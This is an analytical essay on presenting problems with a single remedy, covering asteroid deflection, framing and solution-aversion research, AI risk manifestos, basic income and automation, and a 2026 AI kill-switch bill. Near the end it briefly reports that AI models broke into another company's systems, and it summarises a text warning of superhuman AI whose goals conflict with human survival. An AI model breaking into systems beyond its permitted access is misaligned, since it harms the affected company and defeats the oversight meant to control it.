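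Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut and a founder of B612, objected that NASA had given too much weight to very large asteroids, which are rare, and that non-nuclear methods could handle nearly all realistic cases. They disagreed about which threats to plan for, and both sides could state the disagreement in numbers. In 2010 another National Research Council committee largely settled it by recommending evacuation for the smallest objects, slow pulling or a collision for larger ones found decades ahead, and nuclear explosives for the largest or for those found too late.

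The amount of warning matters because a small push has time to add up. If a push along an asteroid's path changes its speed by Δv, then after a time t the asteroid is out of its old position by roughly

3 × Δv × t

The factor of 3 arises because a change of speed also changes the size of the orbit, so the asteroid drifts further from its old schedule on every lap. Moving it by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometers, takes a push of about 0.7 centimeters per second ten years ahead, or about 7 centimeters per second with only one year of warning. A telescope that finds the asteroid nine years earlier therefore helps as much as making the push ten times stronger.

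NASA then tested the most mature method. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft, weighing about 580 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. NASA had defined success as changing that time by at least 73 seconds, and the collision shortened it by about 33 minutes. If the spacecraft had simply stuck to the surface, it would have changed the asteroid's speed by about 0.8 millimeters per second. The actual change was about 2.7 millimeters per second, because debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push. Engineers had not known how large this push would be and could learn this only by testing. It may be quite different for an asteroid made of other material.

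### Why the asteroid remedies were easier to compare

Congress asked NASA which methods could divert an asteroid, whereas Reagan's panels had to work out how to build a defense he had already announced. Asking for alternatives doesn't guarantee a good answer, but officials who weren't asked for any had little reason to look for them.

NASA could also rate every method by how hard it would push an asteroid. The Department of Energy could similarly compare power satellites with coal by the price of a kilowatt-hour. Nobody has a unit for comparing a missile shield with an arms treaty, since the value of each depends on how the other side reacts, for example by building decoys to get past the shield.

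Asteroid deflection could also be tested on a small scale. DART tested the method on a real asteroid for about $330 million. O'Neill, by contrast, thought that a much smaller space colony would be "little more than a renamed space station", unable to build the larger colonies that were supposed to repay the investment. SDI's engineers could test single interceptors, but not a whole shield against a thousand missiles at once.

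Even so, the search for asteroids, the dullest remedy, lagged behind. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 meters wide by 2020. By 2022 astronomers had found fewer than half. That March, six months before DART reached its target, the White House's proposed budget included a two-year delay, to 2028, for the space telescope meant to find the rest. The telescope's price of about $1.2 billion, nearly four times DART's, may explain the delay just as well as a preference for a collision would.

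## What happens when a problem is presented with only one remedy?

Congress asked NASA for several ways to divert an asteroid. Campaigners, companies and legislators more often offer one remedy and argue for it mainly by showing how serious the problem is. But the seriousness of a problem does not by itself justify a particular remedy, and people who dislike the remedy may start to doubt that the problem is as serious as claimed.

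### The missing premise

A proposal that pairs a problem with a single remedy usually rests on two claims: the problem is real, and the remedy would help. Both can be true even if the remedy is a bad choice. Choosing it is justified only if no alternative, including keeping current policy, would do more good on balance. The British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister* satirized arguments that omit this comparison: something must be done, this is something, so we must do it.

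Suppose a school's lunch queue lasts 20 minutes, and each minute cut from it is worth $4,000 a year to the school. A serving robot costs $30,000 a year and shortens the queue by a quarter. Hiring a second server costs $20,000 a year and halves it. The table shows the school's yearly gain from each remedy, after costs, for this queue and for one twice as long.

| Remedy | 20-minute queue | 40-minute queue |
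|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Second server alone | +$20,000 | +$60,000 |
| Robot added to a second server | −$20,000 | −$10,000 |

With a 20-minute queue, the robot would help but isn't worth its price. If a parent then proves that the queue lasts 40 minutes, the robot becomes better than nothing, which seems to strengthen her case for it, but the second server's advantage over the robot also grows, from $30,000 to $50,000. Evidence that a problem is worse than people thought makes most remedies more valuable, so it is rarely a reason to prefer one of them. It can be a reason when the cheaper remedy stops working at a larger scale, as when the queue is too long for two servers to clear before lunch ends. The last row is a response to the suggestion that the school could have both.

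People may also judge a single remedy too kindly. *Side effects may include* reports an experiment in which people rated policies on seven subjects, then rated them lower after the researchers asked them to list the consequences. The researchers found no sign that education or reflective thinking protected anyone from this bias. They had written nearly all the policies themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, so the drop may be a different size for real proposals. A rival remedy could reduce the problem, since its supporters have a motive to point out the first one's side effects.

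### How a remedy gets attached to a problem

Political communication researchers include the remedy in their definition of framing. According to Robert Entman's 1993 article, a frame selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable in a way that defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. The headline "Outdated kitchens leave children hungry" does the first three and hints at the fourth, since the obvious remedy for an outdated kitchen is a new one. Entman noted that a frame need not perform all four functions, but *Their Economy and Our Health*, a study of climate messages, also includes a recommended treatment in its shorter list.

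In 1988, the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied the peace movement, distinguished three framing tasks. *Diagnostic framing* says what is wrong and who or what is to blame, *prognostic framing* says what to do about it, and *motivational framing* gives people a reason to join in. Members of a movement can agree on the diagnosis but quarrel bitterly over the remedy, so the diagnosis doesn't determine the remedy.

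In a later review, Benford and Snow observed that a diagnosis tends to narrow which remedies seem reasonable. If the parent blames the queue on having only one person to serve the food, the school board will think about serving it faster and may never consider letting half the classes eat half an hour later. So even a careful comparison of remedies can miss a good one because of how somebody described the cause.

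Stories tie a problem and its remedy together more tightly. In the Narrative Policy Framework, which the political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth set out in 2010, a policy story has a setting, a plot, characters who are victims, villains or heroes, and a moral, which is the policy. A plot that ends with the hero's remedy working leaves little room for others that might have worked better. This could be one way that the modest persuasive effect of stories benefits a particular remedy, although researchers seldom tested for this in their experiments on that effect.

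The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account of how remedies become attached to problems in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. He described problems, proposals and politics as three mostly independent streams. Officials learn of problems through statistics, disasters and complaints. Specialists develop proposals and revise them, often for years. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. From time to time a *policy window* opens, and a *policy entrepreneur*, someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, attaches that proposal to a problem officials currently care about.

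The proposal may be older than the concern it is meant to address. Kingdon's interviewees said that advocates of urban mass transit first promoted it as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage. O'Neill's space colonies were likewise promoted as a remedy for a series of problems.

Kingdon's account explains bundled proposals without reference to science fiction. A policy window may close within months, so the remedy attached to a problem is often whichever one is ready. He also found that the proposals that survive earlier scrutiny by specialists tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the specialists' values. If he is right, a dull proposal that has already been drafted should usually beat a cinematic one that hasn't. A proposal's fit with science-fiction imagery could still matter earlier, by keeping people interested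 in it during the years before it is attached to a problem, but Kingdon didn't study that.

### When people dislike the remedy

It is also a mistake to conclude from a bad remedy that the problem isn't real. Yet people's opinions on the two tend to go together. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more firmly in climate change gave more support to a carbon tax or a cap on emissions with tradable permits, and that the link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. Belief may produce support, but as they point out, opposition to the policy might instead produce disbelief.

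*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested the second possibility. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes one of the experiments, in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. They then evaluated either a regulatory policy, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or a free-market policy, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulatory policy and 55% of those who saw the free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

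Another experiment found a similar reaction among people with liberal views on guns, who were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws instead of tighter ones. Solution aversion therefore isn't limited to one party, and it isn't a general hostility to science.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If the largest had been split evenly by party and policy, each policy group would have had only 47 Republicans. With groups of that size, an observed gap of 33 points (22% versus 55%) means the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 52 points. Comparing two remedies also can't show whether the regulation lowered belief, the market policy raised it, or both.

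*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) partly separated these effects by starting with issues that did not divide liberals from conservatives. In four experiments, the two sides came to disagree about an issue's importance after the researchers paired it with a liberal or a conservative remedy. People played the problem down when they disliked the remedy. They exaggerated it when they liked the remedy, which Kafka and colleagues call *solution attraction*. In one experiment, the belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss helped explain the effect.

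Image fit might also work through solution attraction. Someone who likes the idea of a serving robot, for example, might come to think the lunch queue is a serious problem. But the remedies in these experiments appealed to people's politics, and it is unknown whether a remedy's resemblance to a film has the same effect.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2014 experiments exactly. The closest study is *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment about COVID-19 with 438 Americans in September 2020. Each participant watched a one-minute video that emphasized either government regulation or market competition as the way to deal with the disease. The videos ended with experts' estimates of US deaths by the end of the year, which were 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

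Conservatives estimated more deaths after the market video than after the regulation video, as solution aversion predicts, but only for the case in which people followed the guidelines. When the researchers sorted people by support for free markets instead of ideology, the effect appeared only in the other case. These results support the theory but don't clearly confirm it. Liberals' estimates did not depend on the video, but the market video made liberals less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines.

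People who doubt a problem after hearing the remedy may do so because they distrust the speaker's motives, which is a better reason than wishful thinking. If a stranger tells a shopkeeper that burglaries are rising and then offers to sell her an alarm, she would be sensible to trust the crime figures a little less, because the stranger had a motive to exaggerate them. A Republican who hears a temperature forecast together with a carbon tax might likewise find the speaker less credible and doubt the forecast.

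### Scientists who recommend a remedy

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, examined credibility directly. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults a passage from a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr. Wilson, about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, and the others added either a fairly uncontroversial remedy or a controversial one. For flu, the fairly uncontroversial remedy was signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

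Participants rated Wilson's honesty, competence, concern for society and other qualities on a scale from 1 to 8. The table shows how much his average rating changed compared with the version that had no remedy. Asterisks mark changes too large to be easily explained by chance. The last column shows how controversial a separate group had found the more controversial remedy, on a five-point scale.

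| Topic | Uncontroversial remedy | Controversial remedy | How controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.17 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.50 |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 | 3.82 |
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 4.10 |

Recommending a remedy lowered the scientist's credibility in only one of eight cases. The loss of 0.38 was noticeable but modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. For severe weather, even the controversial remedy, limits on building near the coast, made Wilson more credible than recommending no remedy.

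Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory flu shots did worse because they would affect everyone, while few people own land on the coast. Readers of the flu-shot version thought Wilson was less interested in informing the public and more influenced by his political views, much as the shopkeeper might think of the alarm salesman. The readers' own politics did not explain the difference between topics. If solution aversion were at work, we would expect a partisan split, so this result counts slightly against it, though Beall and colleagues measured trust in the scientist, not belief in the danger.

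In the table, the more controversial the remedy, the worse it was for Wilson's credibility. Ratings from participants in the main experiment put the four remedies in the same order. But four topics would line up in this order by chance about one time in 24, and Beall and colleagues think the topic and the particular remedy mattered more than the degree of controversy. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire mistakenly had eight buttons for each answer but numbers only from 1 to 7. Every group saw the same faulty scale, so it probably didn't cause the differences between groups.

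Wilson never recommended more than one remedy. Beall and colleagues mention the policy scholar Roger Pielke's distinction between an *issue advocate*, who argues for a particular course of action, and an *honest broker*, who sets out several. They tested only the advocate. According to Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, Kafka and Campbell advise people to offer several solutions, because an audience that hears only one can easily reject the whole issue. This is something close to the broker's role. The advice is plausible, but testing it would take a version of the article in which Wilson lists both the signs and the shots. Some readers might then object to the shots and forget the signs.

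### Three accounts of AI risk

Schools of thought in AI policy pair a diagnosis with a preferred kind of governance. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three of these schools by closely reading one text from each. They asked how each text imagines the future, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much power people have to change course.

| Text | Main problem | Preferred response |
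|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction | Companies are racing to build superhuman AI whose goals would conflict with human survival | International agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with an "off switch" |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Stagnation, fear of technology and too much regulation | Free markets and faster technological growth |
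| *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalized groups | AI that serves those who already have power and makes inequality worse | Research led by affected communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are *deterministic*, meaning that each describes a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the response it favors. They think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider. They say MIRI's text gives readers a choice between drastic international action and losing control of the future, while the choice in Andreessen's is between markets and decline.

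More than one side uses imagery from fiction. The familiar picture of an off switch supports a remedy. Andreessen, by contrast, associates people who worry about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, so the resemblance to fiction counts against their diagnosis.

Three texts can't represent three movements. MIRI is an old and prominent organization, but many people who worry about extinction from AI favor other remedies, such as testing or technical research. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose texts that resemble manifestos, which are written to promote a program. The same groups might be more willing to consider alternatives in their technical reports or replies to government consultations. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot, not a survey of every position.

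A proposal can recommend a single remedy and still give reasons for rejecting the alternatives. MIRI argues that AI companies and researchers are not approaching the problem in "an effective and serious way." This is a reason, though a debatable one, to think that leaving safety to the companies will fail. Andreessen likewise argues that markets work better than central control. Few proposals insist, as DAIR does, that people consider not building a system at all.

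The evidence that such texts influence governments is weaker. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to policies whose assumptions resemble those in the texts, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which treated the amount of computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. But they say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out. One of their examples, the UK's AI Security Institute, studies both catastrophic risks and present ones such as bias and misuse, which counts against the idea that a single picture crowds out the rest.

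National AI strategies show more clearly that a diagnosis leaves room for choice. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, mostly published between 2017 and 2020. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, said other countries were competing, and called for national leadership in nearly the same terms, but they set out quite different national paths. Bareis and Katzenbach warn that the choice can become hard to reverse, because governments commit large sums to the path they have announced.

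Oldenburg and Papyshev favor a remedy of their own, which they call pragmatic governance. Governments would record the harm and good that AI actually does, try policies on a small scale, and revise them. One objection they answer is that some disasters happen only once and leave nobody to learn from them. They reply that governments can treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, and that most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. They leave open whether this will remain true, and if it doesn't, their remedy would fail in the case that matters most to MIRI.

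### The case for offering one remedy

A warning with no remedy may frighten people without getting them to do anything. In 1965 the psychologists Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students pamphlets that warned about tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map with the health center marked and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of those students got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only a pamphlet. More frightening pamphlets did not lead to more vaccinations.

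Research on climate messages supports the same conclusion. *More than scientists* describes a study by Hine and colleagues of 60 messages about adapting to climate change. Messages with concrete advice made people more willing to act, even in the group most dismissive of the problem. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) describe a 2011 experiment in which dire warnings reduced skepticism when they came with solutions and increased it when they didn't. This pattern appeared only among people with a strong belief that the world is just, and psychologists disagree about whether hope and fear combine in this way, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the vaccination figures.

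A legislature also needs a definite text to vote on. A list of ten possible remedies with no recommendation can leave a committee no closer to a decision, and opponents of any action can always ask for another comparison. Supporters of a guaranteed income might reasonably say that they pair it with forecasts of automation because legislators can't vote on a forecast alone.

These are good reasons to recommend one remedy, but not to hide the others. A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis usually recommends an operation without first describing every treatment. The patient can rely on her because she knows the alternatives and will explain, if he asks, why she prefers surgery to antibiotics. Someone who proposes an AI law could do the same by naming the next best remedy and explaining when it would be the better choice. This would take only a paragraph, and a committee could still vote on the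 law.

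## Does a forecast of automation lead to a basic income?

A *basic income* is a regular cash payment that a government makes to everyone, whether or not they work. Many of its supporters pair it with a forecast that machines will take most jobs. Martin Ford, a software engineer and businessman, did so in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots*. Robin Hanson replied in a review that people who want a basic income can argue for it without mentioning robots.

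### Ford's argument

Machines have displaced workers for at least 200 years, but technological progress has so far created far more jobs than it has destroyed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015), Ford thinks this time is different because robots threaten almost all jobs. A farm worker who lost his job to a tractor could move to a factory, but a clerk who loses her job to software may find that software can do her next job too. Ford also expects new industries to hire few people, since Google and Facebook have few employees relative to their sales. He doubts that more education would solve the problem, because machines are learning to do skilled work as well.

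Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. If wages shrink, more income goes to the owners of the machines, who spend a smaller fraction of it. Ford writes that a very wealthy person may buy an expensive car but won't buy thousands of cars. Businesses would lose customers, and the economy could collapse despite being able to produce more than ever. A guaranteed income would let people without jobs keep buying things, so even business owners who don't mind inequality have a reason to support it.

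Ford thought the change had already begun. Barker, in *Rise of the Robots*, lists the trends Ford cited, including stagnant wages, a falling share of income for labor and a shrinking labor force. If Ford is right, people will need income from something other than wages, but it doesn't follow that this income should be an equal cash payment to everyone.

### Hanson's objection

In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, Hanson (2015) first disputed Ford's evidence. Ford relied on a well-known estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, but that estimate was based mainly on two researchers' own judgment of 70 kinds of jobs, of which they labeled 30 automatable and 40 not. Hanson also argued that computer prices had fallen for 70 years without any jump in the rate at which machines displaced workers, and that wage inequality had grown worldwide for centuries without the collapse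 in spending that Ford feared.

Hanson's main objection would hold even if the evidence were better. Someone who dislikes inequality can support *transfers*, payments from richer people to poorer ones, whatever its cause. A government could increase transfers whenever inequality grew too large, or set up a basic income to do this automatically. "All that stuff about robots is a distraction," he wrote. He suspected that Ford talked about robots because most people weren't very bothered by inequality and needed something else to scare them, but this guess about Ford's motives has no bearing on whether the argument works.

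The objection succeeds against anyone who supports a basic income only because they dislike inequality. But a forecast of automation could still matter if it changed how large the transfers should be, who should pay for them or when they should start.

### What the forecast changes

Suppose a government wants to give $12,000 a year to every adult who can't find work. If u is the share of adults in that position, paying every adult costs 1/u times as much as paying only them. That is 20 times as much when u is 5%, but only 1.25 times as much when u is 80%, and the government no longer has to check who is really looking for a job. Taxes can recover some of the money from people who still earn, so the true difference is smaller, but it still shrinks as joblessness rises. Mass unemployment is therefore a much stronger reason to pay everyone than ordinary inequality is.

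Automation would also change who can pay. If a basic income costs a fraction b of national income, and workers receive a fraction L of that income, a tax on wages alone would need a rate of

b / L

A basic income worth 20% of national income would require a 38% wage tax when labor's share of national income is 53%. If labor's share fell to 30%, the rate would be 67%, and at 15% the tax would have to exceed everything workers earn. A government that expects such a fall needs to plan a tax on capital, meaning profits, shares and property.

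Raising transfers after inequality has risen works well if inequality rises slowly. If most jobs disappeared within a few years, a government without a system for paying people would have to build one during the crisis. Hanson accepts a version of this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he writes that people need to set up insurance against automation well before the problem appears.

The choice of policy also depends on the kind of automation. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, new kinds of expert work replace the old, and the main task is helping people through the change. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value, and the task is to keep democracy stable when the labor market no longer spreads income widely. Retraining could help a great deal in the first future but very little in the second.

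Ford's forecast of mass joblessness strengthens the case for universal payments funded by capital, but it doesn't show that cash payments are better than, say, giving everyone shares in the companies that own the machines.

### Hanson's bets and his own forecast

Hanson backed his doubts about rapid automation with money. He described the terms in *AI Boom Bet Offers* (Hanson, 2014).

| What Hanson bet | His stake against the other side's | Level when he offered the bet | Outcome |
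|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of US income won't fall below 40% by 2025 | $1,200 against $100 | 58% | 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Computer and electronics hardware won't rise above 5% of US GDP by 2025 | $1,000 against $50 | 1.56% (in 2012) | About 1% in 2024 |

Hanson won the labor bet, though he reported in January 2025 that he couldn't find the man who owed him $100. The figure for late 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He almost certainly also won the hardware bet. FRED's data series *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts computer and electronics manufacturing at $300 billion in 2024, in an economy of about $29 trillion, so the industry's share would have had to grow fivefold in a year for him to lose.

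These wins are weak evidence of who was right. Odds of 12 to 1 make sense for anyone who thinks the chance of losing is below 1 in 13, or about 8%. Someone more worried than Hanson might have put that chance at 20% and still expected him to win. The hardware bet also used a poor measure. Hanson reasoned that better software would increase demand for computers, but GDP counts only what a country produces itself. American companies could buy enormous numbers of imported chips without changing the figure much.

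Labor's share did keep falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Ford was right about the direction, but the cause is less clear. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with automation as a more recent factor. Hanson had expected that labor's share might keep falling for reasons other than automation.

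His forecast about AI did much worse. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had advanced toward human-level ability in the past 20 years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10%. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take

20 / 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

He concluded that broadly capable human-level AI should take even longer than two to four centuries. A commenter on *Ford's Rise of Robots*, Hanson's blog post about the review, objected that most experts expected it in two to four decades.

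AI has progressed faster than Hanson estimated. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they already write most of the leading AI companies' software. They now solve nearly all the problems on the FrontierMath test. Hanson's method failed because it assumed that the next 20 years would look like the last 20, and it relied on researchers' impressions of how much work remained.

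Hanson was right that Ford went from forecasting automation to proposing a basic income without comparing that remedy with others, but he was badly wrong about how far away the technology was. Readers who agreed with his criticism of the basic income argument had no reason to accept his timetable as well.

### Jobs in 2026

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI in US payroll records, but it did find a growing gap among people aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

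The 19% is the fall in employment in the exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the differences began before AI tools were widely used.

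In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the effect in unemployment. Graduates mostly enter the job market in summer, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant increase in unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. The two results may be compatible, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not unemployed.

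In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that companies using AI intensively have about the same total employment as other companies. US productivity figures don't suggest mass replacement of workers either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

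If AI is causing the fall in hiring, the people it has hurt most so far are those who never got a first job. A basic income would reach them, but nearly all of the money would go to other people. Tax breaks for companies that keep their workers would not help them. A proposal by the think tank American Compass fits this problem better. It would pay for trainee positions with money that now subsidizes higher education. Anthropic includes the proposal in a list of possible economic policies.

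### The OpenResearch cash trial

Researchers have tested cash payments more thoroughly than most futuristic remedies. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran one of the largest trials. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on this trial, which enrolled 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment increased household income by about 40%.

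The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less per week than the others. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to participate in the labor market, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower. Other adults in their households also worked less. For every dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so the household still gained about 72 cents. People used the extra time mainly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they felt better only in the first year.

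These figures come from a revision in January 2026. An earlier summary of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put the fall in participation at about 2 points. Results from other trials vary even more. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized US trials. On average, the payments raised the share of people employed by 0.8 points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients they lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, because in many of the small ones researchers lost track of a lot of participants.

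None of this tests Ford's argument directly. The OpenResearch payments went to people who could find work, at a time when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, whereas Ford was concerned with people for whom there is no work. If machines did most jobs, society would lose little when people worked a few hours less per week, so the main drawback found in the trial would matter less. The trial also could not show what happens to prices, taxes or wages when everyone in a country gets the money.

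A trial that compares larger cash payments with $50 a month can't show whether cash is better than another remedy. To test that, researchers would have to spend the same amount on wage insurance or training for a comparable group.

### Other ways to replace lost wages

Several remedies fit Ford's diagnosis, and each suits a different amount of automation.

| Remedy | Who gets the money | When it works badly |
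|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Everyone | Few people have lost work, so most of the money goes to people who haven't |
| Wage insurance | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | No jobs are available, or the people affected never had one |
| Earned-income credit | People with low earnings | People have no earnings at all |
| Shared ownership of capital | Everyone with a stake | The companies in the fund aren't the ones that profit |
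| Automation insurance | People who bought it | Many jobs disappear, but not enough to trigger a payment |

*Wage insurance*, which the economist David Autor supports, replaces part of the pay that workers lose when they move to a lower-paid job. A woman who loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000 might receive half the difference, $10,000 a year, for two years. An *earned-income credit* adds to low wages through the tax system, so it rewards work. Both are sensible responses if automation pushes people into worse jobs, but they don't help people who can't get a job.

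*Shared ownership* would give people income from the machines themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 under which large AI companies would hand over 50% of their shares to a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. The Chinese news site ifeng describes the bill in 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a survey of seven competing remedies. If the companies are worth V in total, the yearly payout is

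0.50 × 0.05 × V = 0.025V

Suppose the companies are worth $4 trillion. The fund would pay out $100 billion a year, or about $290 for each of 340 million Americans. To pay everyone $1,000 a month, the companies would have to be worth about $160 trillion. The fund could not replace wages today, but its payments would grow with the companies' value, so nobody would need to forecast automation correctly to set them.

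Hanson's own remedy pays only if mass automation happens. On Overcoming Bias, he suggests defining the event precisely, for example as a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. Suppose a share in a global index fund costs $100. A bank could split it into two tickets, one redeemable for the share if the event happens by 2040, and the other if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will be redeemable, so together they should cost $100. If investors think the event has a 5% chance, the first ticket might cost about $5, or more if they expect automation to raise share prices sharply. Workers would buy the first kind of ticket, and investors who doubt the event would buy the second. The public could also use the price as a running estimate of the risk.

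Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But that is the fair price for insuring only one year's wages. Insuring 20 years of wages would require a $600,000 payout, with a fair price of $6,000 a year before allowing for interest. Poorer workers couldn't afford that, so a government would have to buy the tickets for them. The threshold is also a problem, because the tickets would pay nothing if participation fell to 20%, even though that would be a disaster.

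Hanson says he has never persuaded any of the many people worried about AI to pursue the idea. We would expect this if remedies get attention by resembling films, since few films feature investments such as index funds. But he also thinks regulations may prevent banks from selling the tickets to workers, which would discourage anyone from trying. Basic income also has supporters whose reasons don't depend on automation. The libertarian Charles Murray, for instance, favors it as a replacement for a patchwork of welfare programs.

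### What AI company leaders propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now treats basic income as a remedy for one possible outcome. In his June 2026 essay he called for better data on job losses and incentives to keep people employed, according to Fortune (2026). He would add a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly recommends incentives to retain workers for milder disruption, larger unemployment insurance for a "10% scenario", and a basic income or public wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment.

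This avoids Ford's mistake because it matches each remedy to a future, but it requires governments to notice quickly which future they are in. Amodei doubts they will be that quick, and opens the essay with Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He favors giving people a share of computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute", or a stake in a public wealth fund. Elon Musk forecasts that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income", so nobody needs to save money. Autor and Thompson, by contrast, expect scarcity to continue in both of the futures they describe. If Musk's forecast is even ten years too early, people who take his advice could reach old age with no savings.

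Public ownership has gained support from unlikely allies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes President Trump and Sanders as both open to it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders agreed, and Musk promised a SpaceX share to every American child.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be offering shares to protect themselves from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it passed a law that reduced the company's value.

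## Why did a kill switch for AI reach Congress in 2026?

A *kill switch* is a way to stop a machine quickly in an emergency. Lawn mowers and motorboats have them. On July 23, 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require one for the most powerful AI systems. The sponsors had a complete draft before OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into another company's systems, so the disclosure doesn't explain why they wrote the bill. Legislators elsewhere had proposed shutdown requirements for AI years earlier.

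### From June to December

The US government had already indirectly caused the shutdown of two AI models in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. In an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein called this power a kill switch. He argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

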